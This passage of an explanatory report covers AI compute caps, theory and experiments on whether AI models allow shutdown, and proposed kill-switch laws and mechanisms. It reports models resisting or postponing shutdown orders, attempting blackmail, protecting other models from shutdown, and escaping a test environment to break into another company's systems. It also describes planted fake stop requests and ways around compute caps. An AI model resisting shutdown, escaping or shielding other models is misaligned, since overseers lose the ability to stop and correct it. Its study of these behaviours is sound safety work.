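A cap would hurt investors, who are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and it would delay any medicines or other inventions that larger models might have helped to produce. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, expects opposition to grow as society comes to depend on AI. He would let people keep using existing models, so that a cap prevented only future improvements. He also suggests that governments start with less disruptive steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, and decide about a cap later. That makes sense if they are unsure they will need one, since chips already scattered around the world would be hard to find later.

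Some developers and governments would cheat. They could smuggle chips, hide them at military sites, or spread one training run across many clusters that are each too small to need permission. Barnett answers that few factories make advanced chips, so governments could track new chips fairly easily. Inspectors could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive checks between rivals. Under those treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted monitoring of their nuclear sites.

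A cap on computing power is much harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Barnett adds that no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. A training cap therefore has to work before anyone trains the model, whereas a boiler's safety valve can still release steam after the pressure has risen too far.

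A cap would also give great power to whoever issues the licences, since they could shut down a rival company or a whole country's computers by refusing to renew a licence. Aguirre concedes that within a country this would look much like nationalising computation. He thinks it safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI, and suggests that chips could require signatures from several regulators and report only how much calculation they did. Requiring several signatures would protect the governments whose regulators sign, but other governments would have to trust them. Barnett advises selling fewer chips to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. This would make tracking easier but give those companies more power.

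Training compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the older GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A chess network trained with 10²⁷ operations would still only play chess. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were the same size as the unfiltered ones but contained far less information about biological weapons.

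Aguirre agrees that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. He would therefore regulate models mainly by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are, with compute as a backstop. He would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. Boilers also needed a second safeguard, because their pressure didn't indicate when the water was low.

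### A gauge without a known bursting pressure

Steamboat inspectors could use water to test a boiler safely above its working pressure, but AI has no equally safe test. Somebody has to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations to learn what it can do, and if it turns out to be dangerous, training it has created the danger. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early. Acting early avoids the need to find the exact limit, but means giving up some models that would have been harmless.

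The level of computing power at which AI becomes dangerous, wherever it is, also falls as training methods improve, much as rust lowers the pressure at which a boiler bursts. A boiler inspector could measure how thin the iron had become, but a regulator setting next year's compute cap would have to choose among estimates of how fast training methods improve, which range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

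## Experiments on whether AI models let themselves be switched off

A cap on compute has to work before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model is running, people need a way to stop it, and that is less dependable if the model can interfere. Unlike boilers and reactors, which often had faulty safeguards but could not understand them, some AI agents can read a shutdown notice, understand it and act on the computer that delivers it. In the largest test so far, all seven models usually stopped when told to, but none did so every time. Researchers disagree about whether the exceptions show that models tend to protect themselves or mostly reflect confusion about the instructions.

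### Why most goals give a reason to stay on

Suppose somebody sends a robot to fetch coffee. If a person switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so the robot is more likely to succeed if nobody can reach the switch. The AI researcher Stuart Russell sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it can't deliver the coffee otherwise.

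Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, cites earlier versions of this argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and by Bostrom in 2012. Both noted that staying on helps with a great many goals. People should therefore expect a capable goal-directed system to have a reason to avoid shutdown, even if they don't know its goal.

The argument that a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off applies only if the machine can represent its own shutdown, can affect it, and would still have something to achieve afterwards. AlphaZero has no such reason because its search covers only board positions. An AI agent halfway through a long task may meet all three conditions. Even then, its reason to stay on may be weaker than its other goals, such as doing what its user wants.

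### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) worked out when a robot would leave its off switch alone if it wanted whatever was best for the person in charge but wasn't sure what that was. In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person either allows the action or presses the switch.

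Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A reliable person would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, they allow a good action in 70% of cases and a bad one in 30%, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8.

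| Robot's choice | With a reliable person | With a person who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 6 | 1.8 |

The robot waits because the person's decision is evidence about whether the action is good. A coin toss would provide no evidence, and waiting for one would be worth −1, which is worse than switching off. In this example, waiting is the best choice until the person errs about 43% of the time.

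A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide. Waiting is also worth 10 if the person is reliable, but only 7 if the person errs 30% of the time. Acting at once is still better if the robot thinks the action has a 95% chance of being good, since acting is then worth 8.5 and waiting for the error-prone person about 6.4. The robot would wait only for someone who erred less than about 10% of the time. A machine whose only goal is to benefit people can therefore still have a reason to disable its off switch, if it is confident and they are fallible.

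People would sometimes want a machine not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child a big red off switch.

They also modelled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If an action is worth U, this person allows it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more careless person. With β = 10, the person would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one only 12%, so waiting would be worth about 3.4.

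Designers can't solve the problem just by making a robot doubt everything. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants makes worse decisions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this effect grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is enormous for an agent that writes software.

The game also assumes the hardest part, that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. It further assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer to the person more often or less often.

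### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what happens when an agent's goal could be anything. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it would get by staying on, and to cause one if it prefers what it would get by shutting down.

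For example, suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to continuing to run and 4 to shutting down. The shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 20% chance if the agent interferes. The expected value is 7 for leaving the button alone and 8.8 for interfering, so the agent interferes.

The theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
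- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do after each action.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.
- If it ranks two outcomes equally, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it ranks higher.

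Most of these describe any competent planner. The third is the obvious one to break, by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that developers could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough. Thornley (2025) also points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that tampering is hard to define. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by satisfying its user has done nothing wrong, but one that does so by manipulating the user has resisted shutdown.

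The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but according to the Second Theorem, a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. It prefers four facts to three in a short run, so it must also prefer four in a short run to two in a long run. Two different short results therefore cannot tie with the same long result. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long result, at most six are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about how long it runs. The Second Theorem also assumes that the agent can rank any two options, even if only as exactly equal.

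Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time or resources, but according to Thornley's Third Theorem, any agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will sometimes use them to influence its shutdown. More patient agents will give up more to do this, and patience is also what makes agents useful for long projects.

### Tests on the models of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The team counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

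The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when the prompt did not tell them to comply. When the researchers added an instruction to the user's prompt to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

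Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were mainly confused. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but not how to comply. According to Thorstad, when the DeepMind team told three leading models to comply by carrying on to the next problem, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

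The second result is especially hard to explain by a wish to survive, because a model that valued its survival should have resisted more after learning that it would be wiped. These models seem to have been trying to finish the task. That is still consistent with Omohundro's argument, which doesn't require a survival instinct, only a task that shutdown would interrupt, as it would have in the original experiment.

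In another study, published in March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers similarly found that when models in some earlier experiments attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, it was largely because prompts stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such wording, which businesses hardly ever use, the risk fell almost to nothing. Kahn (2026) reports this finding in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, which mainly covers a different study from the same spring. In that study, all seven models tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown, although nobody had told them to or stressed the importance of their task.

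Clearer wording is a good remedy when an operator has time to write it. In an emergency, the operator may type only "stop now", without a reason or instructions for complying. A food processor's off button works without any explanation from the cook.

### Tests on the models of 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested newer models with this kind of short order. They cut off recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to continue from there. They used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six versions of the request and ten positions for each version, which made 63,000 trials across seven models.

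The shutdown requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to an announcement that an emergency took priority over the work. An agent on the internet may receive fake requests, so each model could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. The model could then stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and continuing the task as failures to comply.

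Failures were rare overall, at 0.8% of responses on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (where agents work by typing commands), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. But the rates varied widely between models. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment in which the models had no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. In a third experiment, they planted fake shutdown requests in files the agent had to read, and stopping counted as a failure.

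| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
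| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, models that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for strangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine stop requests but obeyed most fake ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed no fake requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. Reactor designers face a similar trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms, but with an AI agent, an attacker can cause a false alarm on purpose by faking a stop request.

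The check seems to reduce this conflict. Across the two sets of tasks compared, failures to comply fell from about 12% to about 2% when it was available. The models with the check also had a named operator and a reminder in each request, so the signature may not account for the whole drop. The researchers did not repeat the planted requests with the check available.

Models did not always obey verified shutdown orders. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3 verified one request but postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It treated another request, which said that the budget was nearly used up, as a reason to work faster. Confusion about who sent the order can't explain these cases, but the models may have misunderstood what it required.

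Some failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Leaving these out would lower the failure rate from 1.4% to about 1.1%. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious. But most of those responses came from Qwen, and few included the signature check that could have settled the doubt.

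Grok 4.6 complied with shutdown requests far more often than Grok 4 did in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they show that a capable model need not resist shutdown often. Even the low rates of resistance matter at scale. If a model ignored 0.3% of shutdown requests, a company that sent a million of them would have 3,000 agents still running.

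These trials measure only how a model responds to a request that has already arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The goals also came from the prompt, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave if it had picked up a harmful goal in training. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test, and other AI models acting as judges rated the two standard sets of tasks as very likely to be tests. The judges gave the developers' sessions an average score of 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use.

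### Do the theorems and tests point to catastrophe?

Thorstad thinks that people who fear an AI catastrophe draw too strong a conclusion from this evidence. They often say that nobody could rely on switching off a dangerous AI. Thorstad argues that to support this claim, they would have to show that an agent would refuse a request to stop even when its actions were about to destroy humanity or permanently ruin humanity's future.

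The coffee argument does not show this. An agent can have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, give it reason to let itself be switched off. A catastrophe would also defeat most goals that involve people. For example, a robot could not bring its owner coffee if the catastrophe killed the owner.

Thorstad mainly objects that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when asked, because the order changes its preference. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after such a request, which violates the theorem's third assumption. Thorstad accepts that AI may not always do what people want, but thinks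 this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have served it well in training. For any such set that favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep returning to gives an equally likely set that favours staying on. With nine such states to swap, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most about one in ten. Thorstad replies that models do not learn this way. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake.

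He gives four reasons to discount the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues: nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it.

Defenders have a good reply to the example of the dog. Thorstad's argument works for agents that care about what people want, and developers may fail to build such agents. According to Thornley, developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or a model may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it learned. Thornley's standard example of a misaligned agent is one that cares only about making paperclips. If people asked it to stop, it would learn that they disliked its plan, but their dislike would matter to it only if they could get in its way.

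They could also say that nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. Researchers can simulate a catastrophe, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently. The objection about a single study is weaker now than when Thorstad wrote in June 2026, because *ShutdownMod* covers many tasks and found some failures in every model.

I think Thorstad is right that neither the theorems nor the tests show that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But the absence of such proof is not enough for a control lever. An engineer fitting an emergency stop to a lathe needs to know that the stop works every time, even if she has no evidence that the lathe will kill someone. The tests show that asking an AI agent to shut down does not yet meet that standard, so operators also need a way to end the program from outside, without the model's cooperation.

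### Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

To avoid the conclusions of his own theorems, Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer finding five facts to finding four if both runs lasted an hour. It would have no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour run, whatever each achieved. He defines preference by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing at random.

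Thornley uses an example about ice cream to show that people have similar preferences, even though these may sound incoherent. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose the mint with chips over plain mint. Such preferences violate the Second Theorem's assumption that the agent can rank any two options. An agent that has preferences of this kind and meets some further conditions never gives anything up to change how long it runs. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

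Thornley proposes this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. It should be easier to train, because a computer can measure the length of a run exactly, while deciding what counts as manipulation takes judgement.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In one example, the agent can make two moves before shutdown, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets one more move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. For a coin of value c, it receives

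reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9.

Dividing by m means that the 2-point coin in a short run earns as much as the 4-point coin in a long one, so the agent gets no extra reward for choosing the longer run. The first factor penalises repetition. After one short run, a second earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while a long run earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. After ten short runs in a row, an eleventh would earn 0.59 and a long one 1.69. An agent that can't remember what it chose last time does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting the most valuable coin it can reach.

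The agents learned to do roughly this on grids they had never seen. They also collected 11% or 18% more of the value available for their chosen run length than ordinary agents did, depending on the training method. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too much on the grids they had trained on.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training, both chose it about half the time.

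The researchers then tested whether the models would give up some of their score to make a later shutdown more likely, a choice the training had not covered. For example, a model might have an even chance of a short run with a score of 10 or a long run with a score of 40, for an average of 25. It could raise the chance of the long run to 90% by accepting lower scores of 8 and 36. The average would rise to 33.2, so a model that maximised its average score would accept the trade. A neutral model would not, because it would score lower in a run of either length. Training cut the average probability of accepting such trades from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

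That is a large improvement, but a shutdown button that failed a quarter of the time would still be too unreliable. So far, the researchers have tested the method only on small models answering written questions, not on agents doing real work. They concede that neutrality alone would not stop an agent from creating other agents that were not neutral, but argue that such attempts would be easy to spot, because a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide them from people who might shut it down.

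Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares them to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he would be better off not having paid his taxes. The man ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that its actions can keep it running longer, even when running longer would let it do more good.

On the example grid, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 4 points per run, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the farther coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. A neutral agent that chooses evenly between two run lengths always gets at least half of the best possible total, but with ten lengths it might get only a tenth.

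Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out. They chose it because an agent that maximised its total would have to prefer longer runs, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Making the agent safe in this way therefore means losing some performance. The loss should be small for most office work, where people decide how long the agent runs. It would be larger for a machine that has to look after itself. For example, a warehouse robot might not recharge if its training had treated a flat battery as a shutdown.

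### Making shutdown the first goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, develops an earlier idea that an AI's main goal should be to get itself shut down, the opposite of the coffee robot's preference. The AI's second goal would be to do the work people want from it. An AI too weak to reach its off switch would do that work, and one strong enough to reach the switch would turn itself off.

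The AI would run inside two barriers, with the off switch between them. Developers would make the outer barrier as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability could get through it. For example, they might set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the internet, it could reach the page and would have every reason to go there first. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve, with the AI's growing ability in place of pressure.

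Conitzer states four assumptions under which the scheme would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. First, for every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set must be enough to get through the inner barrier. Second, developers must test an AI at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one. Third, that AI must press the switch immediately. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the scheme as an addition to other safeguards.

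Each of them could fail. Developers may not think of every dangerous ability, and a new model may be far more capable than the last. The AI might also put off pressing the switch. If its earlier training taught it to complete every task it receives, it might finish the work first and make large changes to the world along the way. It might also create other AI systems to make sure it stays off.

The scheme has drawbacks even if the AI behaves as intended. The AI may look for the switch when it should be working, although Conitzer expects a well-designed system to give up quickly. More seriously, the AI could find a way to the switch after years of good service, and a hospital that had come to depend on it would lose it without warning.

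Conitzer also doubts that people would heed the shutdown. A company whose model kept turning itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and restart the model, much as steamboat crews hung extra weights on their safety valves.

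## A proposed law: the AI Kill Switch Act

Even an AI model that never resisted shutdown could be hard to stop. Somebody would have to notice that it was doing harm, find the computers it was running on, get control of them, and accept losing whatever useful work it was doing. No US federal law requires AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would require the largest companies to have this ability and let the government order a shutdown.

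### Two incidents behind the bill

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The government did not publish the order's legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, thought it was most likely export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Officials can impose such a restriction immediately by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need.

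In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI disclosed the incident only days before the bill appeared, as TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes. The company had taken days to recognise that its own models were responsible, and an off switch would have been little use until then.

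The bill's sponsors, California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, cite both incidents. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". They want the government to have a clear procedure instead.

### Which companies, and what they must be able to do

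The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would apply to a company that runs a powerful AI system, offers it as a hosted service or through a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 40% of the chip's theoretical speed, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, between the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the Californian one of 10²⁶. Better training methods loosen both kinds of threshold over time, but a threshold in dollars loosens faster because computing also gets cheaper. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this. The Secretary might also need to fix the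 revenue test, which, read literally, could miss a company's newest model, because it earned nothing the year before, or a model that the company uses only internally.

Each company would have to be able to stop inference (running the trained model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. In their announcement, the sponsors also mention throttling, or slowing a model. The bill itself includes throttling among several milder measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the detailed rules, along with disabling a single capability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

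The rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the government has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Companies could therefore have to build the switch three months before they received guidance on how.

The bill does not require companies to test the switch, though the Secretary could use the rules to require regular drills. Steamboat inspectors tested boilers every year, while Chernobyl's operators relied on an emergency stop that nobody had tested in the conditions they faced. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovery, so a company whose switch failed in a real emergency might pay no penalty.

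### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something that its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
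- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Some of these definitions are very broad. An agent that postponed its shutdown for a few minutes to finish repairing code, as one did in the *ShutdownMod* experiments, could count as interfering with a lawful instruction. Companies would have to report every such incident within 15 days of learning of it.

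The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The exception probably no longer covers a model that has escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "structured testing", and a company's lawyers might argue that the test was still going on.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, says it would let the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because it allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Under the second definition,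 the government might have to wait for ten deaths, although concealment or loss of control could justify an earlier order.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, tell users how it affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks compliance by audit or inspection. The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records. Investigators can then study what went wrong, and the company can restart the model if the order was a mistake.

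A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while it waits. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and up to $2 million for other violations. A model that brings in $7.3 billion a year earns $20 million a day, so a company whose model earns more than that might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably deter the company more.

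### Rival bills and California's order

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported that H.R. 9917 was still in committee on 15 September 2026. Two months later, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still listed it as a proposal. The guide also mentioned a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a separate House bill from Representative Thomas Kean. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

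California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require one. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after several incidents in which AI agents left test environments and attacked other organisations. The order did not itself give anyone the power to shut down a model.

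The recommendations appeared on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a proposed state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use it when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut down their models, which the federal bill does not require. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

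California needs new legislation to do these things. Its legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Where a stop can act

In a factory, one switch can stop every machine. An AI service depends on chips, buildings, networks and several layers of software, and a stop can act on any of them. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever controls each of these levels may be neither the model's developer nor its owner. Most levels allow both a narrow stop and a broad one.

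| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the whole site |
| Network | An internet provider or the site's network staff | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Model service | The company that runs the model | Stop one version | Stop inference for everyone |
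| User account | The company that runs the model | Suspend one customer | Suspend every account with a suspicious pattern of use |
| Software that runs the agent | The customer or a software supplier | End one agent | Block the program for all its users |

If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, the company can suspend one account and leave everyone else's service running. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require different companies to coordinate several broad stops. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that the stop worked. Knight Capital's staff could not trace a fault in 45 minutes, even on their own servers.

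H.R. 9917 would cover only some of these levels. It would require a company that offers a powerful model as a service to be able to stop the model and suspend accounts. It would not require an internet provider, or a data centre that only rents out chips, to be able to cut anyone off.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks local switches could have been enough for the incidents so far, but he called stopping an AI system globally "almost impossible".

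### Permission that runs out

Most of these stops work only if an instruction reaches the right machine. A keep-alive signal instead lets a chip run only while permission keeps arriving. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities each minute to keep running. Aguirre's proposal for licensed chips uses the same principle to enforce a cap on computing power.

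Each message would carry a digital signature, which the chip would check against a key stored inside it. The message would also need a serial number or timestamp, so that nobody could record an old one and replay it. A valid message would restart a timer in the chip, and if the timer ran out, the chip would stop calculating. The authorities could therefore stop a chip by withholding messages, even if the data centre's owner refused to cooperate. They would still have to know which chips to cut off, or else stop a large group together.

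Designers would have to choose how long each permission lasts. If it lasts a minute, the authorities can stop a runaway model within a minute by withholding renewal, but every other chip also stops whenever the signal fails for longer than that. Even a signal that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If the authorities renewed the permission every minute but made it valid for an hour, the chips could keep running through all of those failures, but a dangerous model might also keep running for up to an hour.

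A keep-alive system would be a tempting target. Somebody who stole the signing key could keep a forbidden chip running, and somebody who blocked the signal could stop hospitals and banks along with the model. If every chip depended on a single signal, they could all fail at once. Separate signals for different regions and users would reduce this danger. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that a mandatory switch would itself cause a disaster, but that prediction is too strong. The scheme also does nothing about chips that manufacturers have already sold without it.

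### Copies that no single switch can reach

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The Morris worm had no goals of its own and did not delete anyone's files. It usually checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep it out, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. That was often enough for copies to pile up until computers became too slow to use. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet.

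When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend arranged to send anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Many administrators disconnected their computers, which kept out both the worm and the repairs that other programmers were sending. Restarting a computer removed the copies on it, but other computers could reinfect it as soon as it rejoined the network.

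Every infected computer had a working off switch, but nobody could press thousands of them at once. If administrators had cleaned 99% of the 6,000 computers without fixing the weaknesses that let the worm in, the other 60 would have kept spreading it. If the number of infected computers doubled every hour, it would have been back to 6,000 in less than seven hours.

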